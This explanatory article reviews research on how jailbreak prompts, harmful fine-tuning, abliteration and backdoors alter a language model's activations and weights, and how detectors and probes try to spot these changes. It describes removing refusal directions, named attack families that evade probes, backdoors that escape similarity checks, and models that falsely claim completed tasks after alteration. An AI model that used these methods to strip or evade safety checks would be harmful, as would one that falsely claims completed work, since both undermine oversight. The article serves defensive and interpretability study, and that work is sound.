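# How backdoors and jailbreaks change the inside of a neural network, and whether the changed network reveals its origin

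## What is a network's internal structure, and what could it reveal?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is. Developers usually train it first on a very large body of text and later on examples of good conduct, including refusals of harmful requests. People can get around that later training in several ways. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. Someone with a copy of the model can remove the refusals through further training or by editing the model directly. Someone involved in the training can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular word, phrase or pattern (the trigger) appears in the input.

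All of these can lead to the same harmful answer. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used three different methods to make two open models harmful. Each resulting model scored near the top of a five-point harmfulness scale, but their internals differed considerably. The answer alone therefore doesn't show how a model was changed, though the network's internals might, depending on what they contain and how one measures them.

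### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. It learns the weights during training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. The weights make up the file that users download, and a mid-sized open model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them. The network uses the weights to compute activations for each input. These are lost when the run ends unless someone records them.

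The computation starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and giving each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace a token's vector but adds to it. If $x^{(l)}$ is the vector as it enters layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

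$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the stream is the only channel between the parts of the network, across layers and across tokens. This matters to an examiner because any information about the prompt that a late layer uses must have passed through the stream.

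Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token a share, mixes information from those tokens in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. (Textbooks call these shares "attention weights", but they change with every input, so here they count as activations.) The feed-forward part works on each token by itself. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a large set of pattern detectors, each paired with a vector that is added to the stream in proportion to how strongly the detector responds. About two thirds of a model's weights are in these feed-forward parts, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every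 possible next token.

Most of the methods below assume that a concept such as "this request is harmful" corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so that inputs with more of the concept lie further along it. The evidence for this is good for some concepts, but Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) call it a hypothesis in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* and point to counterexamples such as the state of a game board, which networks encode far less simply.

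### What each alteration touches

A jailbreak prompt changes only the model's activations for one input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes it as a direct prompting attack, which requires only the ability to send queries. Because the weights stay the same, an examiner who later receives the model file will find no trace of the attack in it. If the examiner also has the text of the prompt, they can run it again and look at the activations it produces.

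Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes a model's refusals. It can train the model to imitate harmful answers, or it can use reward, where a second model grades the first model's answers and training favours the most harmful ones. Abliteration has a similar effect without training, by editing the weights directly so that the layers no longer write anything along the direction linked to refusal. With either method, the altered weights take part in the computation for every input, including harmless ones such as a request for a cake recipe, even though the answer may be much the same.

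*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that editing a model's weights to remove a direction is mathematically equivalent to leaving the weights alone and subtracting that direction from the activations during every run. Only the weight edit is saved in the model file, so it is copied whenever the file is.

A backdoor is also stored in the weights, through poisoned training examples or direct tampering, but it changes the model's behavior only when the trigger is present. In image recognition, the trigger might be a small square of white pixels. NIST notes that the trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, since otherwise the model would misbehave often enough to make its users suspicious. Such attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants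 (for jailbreaks, the share of attacked requests). The trace in the weights is permanent, but the activations may look ordinary until an examiner happens to try an input containing the undisclosed trigger.

### Three meanings of "origin"

An altered model's origin can mean three things. Its origin by lineage is the base model it descends from. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) distinguishes base models, trained only to continue text, from the instruction-tuned models that developers make from them, and these in turn from abliterated versions, whose safety components somebody has removed or disabled. Origin by method is how someone altered the model, such as by fine-tuning it, editing it, or putting a backdoor in it. Origin by content is the data or trigger they used. An examiner can identify one of these without knowing the others. For example, they might know that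 a model descends from Llama and that someone trained it further, but not what it was trained on.

The access required also differs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between black-box access (only sending queries and reading the answers), white-box access (to weights and activations) and outside-the-box access (to documents, code and training data).

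The method depends on what the examiner suspects. To test lineage, the examiner compares the suspect model with a candidate ancestor, either weight by weight or by running both on the same inputs and comparing activations, as *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does. A measurement used to recognise a model and its descendants is called a fingerprint. To investigate a jailbreak prompt, the examiner needs the prompt and a running model whose activations can be read. To investigate tampering with the weights, the examiner needs the weights and, ideally, a trusted copy of the model from before the tampering. Subtracting the trusted weights from the suspect ones gives the weight difference, which contains every change made in between, innocent or not. Without the trusted copy, it is hard to tell which of several billion weights were altered.

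Queries alone can sometimes reveal what was in a network's training data. In membership inference, an attacker tests whether a given record was in that data, and NIST reports that most such attacks need only black-box access. Its survey also covers work that reconstructed training examples from a network's weights, though for classifiers and not for language models. After a poisoning attack is discovered, an investigator who has the training data can also trace the attack back to the examples that caused it.

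### The measures

Suppose a network's residual stream has just two numbers. Its average is $(3,1)$ over many harmful requests and $(1,1)$ over harmless ones.

**Difference of means.** Subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} = (3,1) - (1,1) = (2,0).$$

Scaled to length one, this is the direction $(1,0)$, and a request's position along it is the request's first number. Arditi and colleagues did the same in real models with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a difference at every layer and each token position after the instruction, and kept the vector that best switched refusal off and on, which is called the refusal direction. Erasing it disabled refusal in 13 chat models.

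The subtraction gives whatever separates the two groups at the position measured, so its label needs care. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and a different direction for refusal a few tokens later, where the chat format marks the start of the model's turn. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) groups prompts differently, by whether the model refused them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the calculation for 11 sets of refusals and obtained distinct directions. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the directions for refusals due to a lack of ability or information.

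**Cosine similarity** compares two vectors by the angle between them and ignores their length:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposed.

**A linear probe** is a simple classifier that reads one property off the activations by a weighted sum:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

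where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets $w$ and $b$. In the toy network, $w = (1,0)$ and $b = -2$ would do. The average harmful request then gets 0.73 and the average harmless one 0.27. Ferrando and colleagues warn that an accurate probe shows only that the information is there. Whether the network uses it is another question, and answering that takes an intervention of the kind Arditi and colleagues made.

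**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares whole networks. It addresses a serious limitation of cosine, which makes sense only if both vectors use the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the entire residual stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. If we rotate the toy network by a quarter turn, the harmful average moves to $(-1,3)$, the harmless one moves to $(-1,1)$, and the direction between them becomes $(0,1)$. Its cosine with the old direction is 0, as if the two networks had nothing in common, although they give identical answers.

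Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. That still gives no reason to expect the seventh coordinate in one network to match the seventh in another trained separately. A fine-tuned model, however, normally keeps its parent's coordinates because it starts from its parent's weights. If the two networks differ in width, the cosine between their vectors can't be computed.

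CKA gets round this by never comparing coordinates across networks. Run $n$ inputs through both, and let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations, one row per input, with each column's average subtracted. Within each network, work out how similar every input is to every other. Then compare the two tables of similarities. In its linear form, from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the result is

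$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It amounts to a cosine between the two tables and runs from 0 to 1, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. Rotation leaves the similarities between inputs alone, so the toy network and its turned copy score exactly 1. Overall scale drops out as well, and the widths need not match.

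Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure ignoring still more, such as any reversible stretching of the space, cannot distinguish between networks whose width is at least the sample size. This problem arises in practice, since Zhang and colleagues used 200 test questions on a model with 4,096 numbers per token.

CKA is also limited by the inputs used to compute it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that a score from a finite sample applies only to the inputs in that sample. A backdoored model could therefore score close to 1 against its clean parent on a thousand ordinary sentences if none of them contains the trigger.

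**AUROC** grades a detector. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{positive}}) > s(x_{\text{negative}})\big),$$

with ties counting half. Say three attacked prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two innocent ones 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs, the attacked prompt wins five, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The name (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) comes from an equivalent definition, the area under a plot of true alarms against false ones as the threshold moves. Anyone who puts the detector to work still has to pick a threshold, and the AUROC does not say how many false alarms that one setting will bring.

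### A jailbreak in two dimensions

Suppose the toy network represents a jailbreak prompt, a harmful request in disguise, at $(1.2, 4)$. Its component along $(1,0)$ is 1.2, which is close to the harmless average of 1 and well below the harmful average of 3. The probe outputs 0.31, so it classifies the prompt as harmless. Zhao and colleagues sort requests into clusters by comparing their cosine similarities with the two group averages. This method also classifies the prompt as harmless, because its cosine similarity is 0.88 with the harmless average and 0.58 with the harmful one.

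Yet the point is far from both groups. It lies 3.0 from the harmless average and 3.5 from the harmful one, while the two averages are only 2 apart. The disguise lowers the first number, which would have marked the request as harmful, but it also raises the second number to 4, when every ordinary request has about 1. The probe misses this change because the second number was about the same in both groups it was trained on. A detector that measured distance from known requests would catch the disguised request, but it might also flag a harmless question in an unusual format.

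Studies of real models have found parallels to both the hidden sign and the created one. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so the hidden sign may still be readable in another direction. *HARC* (2026) finds that the refusal and harmfulness directions are furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and hypothesizes that some successful jailbreaks exploit this gap. For the created sign, Kadali and Papalexakis compared jailbreak and benign prompts in several models and found that they formed clearly separate clusters.

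*TERM* (2026) is less encouraging. It maps several families of jailbreaks at one layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, against four sets of benign prompts. The families scatter over several regions, some overlap with benign inputs, and the layout changes with the benign set used. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because both studies rely on t-SNE, which distorts distances when it reduces thousands of dimensions to a plot, and they plotted different things. Kadali and Papalexakis plotted patterns extracted from the activations, while *TERM* plotted what a single layer adds to the stream. But the toy example, with its single telltale coordinate, probably makes attacks look too easy to detect. A real model may have a different telltale coordinate for each family of attack, and for some families none that stands out.

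## What does a jailbreak prompt change inside a model?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in 13 chat models by erasing a single "refusal direction" from each model's activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. A jailbreak prompt can't edit activations directly, but its wording may have an effect similar to erasing the direction. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the cosine similarity between the last token's activations and the refusal direction dropped markedly when the model processed jailbreak prompts.

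The researchers then used erasure as a stand-in for jailbreaks during fine-tuning. They erased the refusal direction at random layers and tokens, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. Attack success rates fell by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, some of which the training had not covered. This is some evidence that jailbreaks and erasure do similar things inside a model. But the training data also included answers that start harmful and then turn into refusals, which may explain part of the drop.

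### One refusal direction or several?

Later work has kept the causal finding but dropped the idea that there is only one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions instead of computing them from averages. Their method starts from a random vector and adjusts it until adding it causes refusals and erasing it removes them, with as little effect as possible on answers to harmless requests. When they erased a direction found this way, the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was about 40% smaller than with the difference of means.

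The search also turned up whole cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of $N$ basis vectors $b_i$ at right angles to one another (leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero), and each such $r$ controls refusal. Right angles do not make two directions independent, however, because later layers mix what earlier layers wrote. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore added a stricter condition, that intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected across layers, and still found several directions that met it. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) takes a different view of the geometry. It argues that forcing the directions to right angles picks out distinct concepts, and it describes refusal as a region of activation space that several closely related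 directions cover together.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes 11 refusal directions, which typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, though a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Adding any of them had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The style of the refusals differed, with some citing a policy and others asking for missing information. Erasing a direction affected some kinds of refusal more than others. Without the safety direction, the models refused far less often on safety grounds, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that posed other problems, such as being incomplete or beyond their abilities.

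A single direction is enough to switch off a model's safety refusals, but it doesn't capture everything the model computes when it refuses. A jailbreak prompt that reduces activation along one direction may leave other directions involved in refusal active.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A low refusal reading also doesn't show whether the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues studied this in Llama-2-chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. They first removed the template tokens, which the chat format inserts between the user's instruction and the model's answer. This lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench, a list of plain harmful requests, from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Much of the refusal signal therefore seems to form after the instruction ends.

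A model normally refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so its internal signals for harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests the model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the last token of the instruction, the model's representations of the answered harmful requests mostly lay closer to those of other harmful requests. At the last template token, they lay closer to those of other answered requests. The refused harmless requests lay closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second.

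These groupings are only correlations, so the next experiment tested whether the directions cause refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction to Llama 3's activations on harmless instructions made it refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect. Since both directions can cause refusals, this test doesn't show that they do different things.

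Appending a question about whether the request could cause harm separates the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions. The model is told to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not, so judging a request harmful leads to a word that normally signals agreement. With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction flipped the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence for two separate signals, though it comes from fairly small models and a task with only two possible answers.

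Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts on both signals. The harmfulness score averages over all $L$ layers, using activations $h^{(l)}$ at the last token of the instruction:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{(l)},\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h^{(l)},\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big].$$

A positive score means that the prompt resembles harmful requests more than harmless ones. The refusal score is calculated the same way, but at the last template token and with the averages for refused and accepted requests.

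The experiments covered three types of jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes are strings of tokens, found by automated search, that the attacker adds to the end of the request. Templates are ready-made scenarios that the attacker inserts the request into. Both generally drove the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Persuasion prompts, which rephrase the request as a persuasive appeal, sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero as well.

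Zhao and colleagues also use this score as a detector, called Latent Guard, and its results show how often the harmfulness signal remains under each type of attack. Among prompts that had successfully jailbroken a model, Latent Guard classified 91% to 100% of the suffix attacks as harmful, but only 42%, 65% and 75% of the persuasion attacks in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen prompts, did far worse, catching at most 18% of the persuasion attacks. Template attacks were less consistent than their average scores suggest. Latent Guard caught all of them in both Llama models but only 54% in Qwen2.

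### Layers, positions and attacks

The late-layer gap that *HARC* finds between the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B runs from layer 20 to layer 28, while around layer 12 they are most alike. At layer 27, a plot of three successful attacks in *HARC* shows three different patterns:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | active | suppressed |
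| PAIR, which rewrites the request automatically | suppressed | active |
| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code | suppressed | suppressed |

*HARC* reports that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but in its own result for PAIR, the refusal signal was active and the model complied anyway. The averages may hide differences between prompts, or the signal measured at this layer may not determine whether the model refuses.

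The table and the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak's effect on the harmfulness signal depends on whether it changes the request itself. Suffixes, templates and personas add text around the request and often leave the signal in place. Persuasion, rewriting and code disguises change the request, and they can remove this signal too.

The harmfulness signal may also return later. *HARC* measured the activations again during the answer and found both signals strongly active for DAN and PAIR, and moderately active for CodeAttack. By then the model was already producing harmful text. The plot may exaggerate the recovery somewhat, because it shows each attack's value at the token where the signal peaked.

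Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked for the earliest point where a refusal becomes likely. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on pairs of questions that differ in one word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. Then they copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, one position at a time, to see where this would trigger a refusal. Across 40 pairs, copying worked best in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. It worked less well at the last token, where most studies measure refusal.

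Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory. The name may be too specific, because a copied vector carries everything the model has computed at that position, including any harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues could trigger refusals by adding the harmfulness signal alone, so the trajectory might consist largely of that signal.

A suffix attack cannot change the activations of the request before it, because attention draws only on earlier tokens. It can only affect activations at later tokens, including the last one. An attacker who puts text before the request, or rewords it, can change the request's activations.

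### When the attack includes an image

Models that accept images as well as text are often easier to jailbreak. In one test, adding a blank image to harmful text prompts raised the jailbreak success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28% (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*).

One explanation is that images stop the model from recognising harm. Wei and colleagues point out that the evidence comes mainly from tests that move the harmful content from the text into the image. These tests change both the wording and the image, so either could be responsible. Wei and colleagues instead kept the harmful text unchanged and compared the model's activations with and without the image. They also subtracted the mean activation for harmful inputs that the model refused from the mean for harmful inputs that it answered. Scaling this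 difference to length one gives a direction $d$ that points from refusal to jailbreak.

Much of what an image adds has nothing to do with safety, so they measured only the part of the shift that lies along this direction:

$$s = \big(h(\text{image},\text{text})-h(\text{text})\big)\cdot d.$$

Dividing $s$ by the length of the whole shift gives a cosine. It tended to exceed 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and to stay below 0.1 for benign inputs. When Wei and colleagues covered harmful pictures with varying amounts of noise, $s$ and the jailbreak success rate both rose as the content became clearer.

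Interventions suggest that the direction helps cause jailbreaks. Adding it to harmful inputs that LLaVA had refused turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks. Subtracting the jailbreak-related part whenever the cosine exceeded 0.2 lowered the attack success rate on one set of generated images from 77% to 12% and left the model's score on a science quiz unchanged. The direction was computed from different prompts in the same dataset, HADES. Subtraction also worked against attacks that weren't used to compute the direction. For one that shuffles the text and image, the success rate fell from 85% to 15%.

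Wei and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse. In their plots, one axis separates harmful inputs from benign ones and another separates refused inputs from jailbroken ones. Many of the harmful answers also contain safety warnings. This fits the pattern in text attacks, since those also leave the original request intact. The direction $d$ is also built much like Zhao's refusal direction with its sign reversed. The largest model Wei and colleagues tested had 19 billion parameters.

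The direction separated successful jailbreaks from refused harmful inputs with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers. That comparison included no harmless inputs, so it does not measure how often a detector using this direction would wrongly flag them.

### Can a detector find the shift?

Most results so far are averages over many prompts, but a detector has to classify each prompt individually. False alarms matter because most users of a deployed model are not attacking it.

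Kadali and Papalexakis trained classifiers on individual layers of eight models and found that jailbreak and benign prompts were easy to separate even in early layers. They tried to stop attacks on an abliterated Llama-3.1-8B by skipping every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 no longer produced a harmful answer, while 6 of 100 benign prompts produced disrupted output. Garbled replies counted as successes, which is reasonable if the goal is to block harm, but it means that not all 78 were refusals.

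A simpler method is to compare a new prompt with stored examples. The detector SALLIE (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) finds the stored examples whose last-token activations are nearest to the new prompt's and calculates what share of them are malicious. It does this at a range of layers and averages the results. The stored set has about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, covering both jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that try to override those of the application).

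SALLIE's accuracy depends heavily on calibration. Accuracy is usually summarized by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. With all settings tuned to the small model Phi-3.5-vision, SALLIE scored 0.87 on text and images combined and wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign texts. On images alone, a version with only the threshold tuned scored 0.99 with no false positives. Azov and colleagues then reused their settings on Gemma-4-E2B, a model they had not used for tuning. With the old threshold, the F1 score on this model was 0.62 for text and 0.68 for images. Resetting the threshold raised these scores to 0.79 and 0.98. A new model's activations may therefore contain a usable signal even when the old threshold is wrong.

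*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreaks from trends in entropy (a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is) inside the network, without a trained classifier. The best of these measures reached a mean AUROC of 0.941 on Llama-3.1-8B. The trend that indicates a jailbreak is downward in Llama and Qwen3 but upward in Gemma, so the user still has to know which direction to look for in a given model.

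Hu and colleagues built their detector, SALO, to use the trajectory they had traced. It reads the activations of every token across a window of layers, scans them for local patterns, and keeps only the strongest response to each. Averaging the responses instead lowered its detection rate on one type of attack from 100% to zero, which suggests that the signal is confined to a few positions.

SALO was trained on about 5,500 prompts from two safety datasets, after prompts marked as jailbreaks were removed. It was then tested, alongside a linear probe for comparison, on plain harmful requests and three types of attack. The attacks were GCG suffixes; prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer; and AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak text by automated search. The table gives the percentage of each kind of prompt that the probe and SALO detected.

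| Input | Qwen2.5-7B: probe / SALO | Mistral-7B: probe / SALO | Llama-3.1-8B: probe / SALO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain harmful request | 99.0 / 99.0 | 98.7 / 99.0 | 93.4 / 98.3 |
| Prefilling | 96.5 / 99.4 | 68.1 / 99.4 | 87.3 / 98.8 |
| GCG | 82.9 / 88.3 | 71.0 / 96.5 | 64.2 / 85.4 |
| AutoDAN | 99.2 / 98.8 | 32.0 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 100.0 |

All of these rates are at a 10% false-positive rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. Everyday prompts would probably cause fewer false alarms, but Hu and colleagues did not measure this. SALO relies on the model representing the harm in a request, so it may also miss requests in an encoding the model fails to decode, such as Base64.

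### Does a detector learn the attack or its wording?

Many jailbreak prompts use similar wording, such as telling the model to play a character or ignore its rules. A classifier could do well by learning these phrases but fail on an attack that is worded differently.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this objection with plain harmful requests. They trained classifiers on activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, each on one collection of benign prompts and one of malicious prompts. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the same collections but often fell sharply on prompts from other collections. A classifier for Llama-3.1-8B caught 29% of the harmful requests in one unfamiliar collection and 42% in another, and one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught less than 1% in each.

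A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, and uses no activations, scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar collections. This alone proves little, since two methods can pass an easy test for different reasons. Wang and colleagues then ran a more convincing experiment, in which they replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the requests, accuracy rose back to 83% to 100%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

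*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) finds the same weakness by comparing two collections of prompts that are both harmless. A good harm detector should be unable to tell them apart, but a probe in an early layer did so with an AUROC of 0.866, better than its 0.643 for harmful against benign prompts. A probe in a middle layer was much better at detecting harm, at 0.933, yet it also separated the two harmless collections at 0.792. (An attack designed to evade the middle-layer probe always succeeded.)

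These results cast more doubt on some of the scores above than on others. Kadali and Papalexakis took their test prompts from the same collection as the jailbreaks in their training data. Nearly all were persona, role-play and similar instruction-based attacks, with no optimised suffixes, so familiar wording could explain much of their result. The entropy method has no training data to memorise, but its score may partly reflect differences between prompt collections. It compares everyday chat and other benign prompts with AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which Wang and colleagues used as collections of harmful requests.

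The best answer to the objection is to test a detector on types of attack absent from its training. Several studies use a weaker test. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tests its detector, FrameShield, on unseen harmful goals but not on unseen types of attack. Azov and colleagues test on whole benchmarks left out of training, and they note that a rival method, RCS, focuses more on unseen attack strategies.

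Hu and colleagues held out whole attack types by removing the marked jailbreaks from SALO's training data. Memorised attack templates are therefore unlikely to explain SALO's high detection rates, although it could still be responding to the words of the harmful request inside the attack. Latent Guard comes close to holding out whole attack types too, because its reference examples are ordinary harmful and harmless instructions.

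In the same experiment, the linear probe's detection rate on AutoDAN prompts varied widely by model, from about 99% in Qwen and Llama to only 32% in Mistral. The probe also did much better on XSTest than the classifiers of Wang and colleagues, catching at least 93% of plain harmful requests with 10% false positives. More varied training data may be one reason. Another is that Hu and colleagues chose the alarm threshold on XSTest itself, which fixes the false positive rate there but doesn't guarantee the same rate on other harmless prompts.

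## What changes when safety is trained or edited out of the weights?

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can remove its refusals permanently, whereas a jailbreak prompt has to get past them each time. Kabir and Tiganj removed the refusals from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three ways, then compared what was left of the original models.

Supervised fine-tuning trained each model to imitate harmful answers to 64 harmful requests. Reinforcement learning rewarded the most harmful of the model's own answers to such requests. Abliteration edited the refusal direction out of the weights. All six altered models scored close to 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

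### Activations and abilities

Kabir and Tiganj compared the altered models with their originals layer by layer to see how much each method had changed the activations. They used CKA and a related measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA computes the distance between a network's activations for every pair of prompts, then measures how well these distances agree between two networks.

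Both measures gave the same ranking on harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning kept the models closest to the originals, with most of the change in the later layers. Supervised fine-tuning moved them furthest, changing them throughout the network. The effect of abliteration depended on the model. In Qwen it looked much like reinforcement learning, with somewhat more change in the deeper layers, while in Llama the activations began to diverge in much earlier layers.

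Supervised fine-tuning also harmed the models' abilities the most. The table shows percentage scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and following instructions (IFEval).

| Model and test | Original | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 85.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 71.3 |
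| Qwen, IFEval | 68.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 68.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama, IFEval | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |

Reinforcement learning seems to do almost no harm here, but in Llama it lowered the score on TruthfulQA from 55 to 45 and on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 64 to 49. Abliteration did less harm on both. In Qwen, abliteration lowered the score on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic statements, from 83 to 68, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. Only supervised fine-tuning clearly stands out as more harmful in both models.

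After reinforcement learning, the models claimed to have completed tasks they had no means of doing and made up facts about things that don't exist. On a test about such nonexistent things, the share of questions Llama wrongly accepted rose from 16% to 97%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 98%, whereas the abliterated Llama stayed at 13%. Another 50 training steps that rewarded the reinforcement-trained Llama for admitting its limits lowered its rate to 2%, but the model remained harmful. An examiner therefore can't rely on this symptom to identify the method.

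### Does the altered model still recognise harm?

Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models to assess harmful requests instead of answering them. Each model rated how far a request broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it asked for. After reinforcement learning, both models' ratings were nearly the same as the originals', even though the models would carry out the same requests when asked directly. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratings collapsed in both models. The abliterated Llama's ratings stayed close to the original's, while the abliterated Qwen's changed more, but less than after supervised fine-tuning.

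However, a model can give a bad rating for many reasons. Kabir and Tiganj ruled out formatting errors by reading each rating from the probabilities of the permitted reply tokens. But the fine-tuned models failed about three quarters of an instruction-following test, so they may not have followed the rating task.

Activation measurements suggest that supervised fine-tuning can leave harm recognition in place. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, yet the harmfulness signal at the last token of the instruction hardly changed. This fine-tuning was probably mild, because each model had generated the compliant answers itself while steered away from refusal, so they were close to what it could already write.

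*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an older study, shows how a model could keep the signal and still give poor ratings. It compared two fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with ten training examples. One used openly harmful requests and answers. The other taught the model a new identity and trained it to start each reply by introducing itself. Both raised the model's harmfulness score from about 1 to about 4.5 out of 5.

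Leong and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at each layer of the original model and tested whether it still separated harmful from harmless requests in the attacked ones. After the identity attack, it worked about as well as before. After training on harmful answers, it still worked in the middle layers but much less well beyond layer 19. If the same happened in Kabir and Tiganj's models, the harmfulness signal could be present midway through the network and no longer reach the rating. (The signal could also have moved to a different direction in the upper layers, where a probe built on the original model would miss it.)

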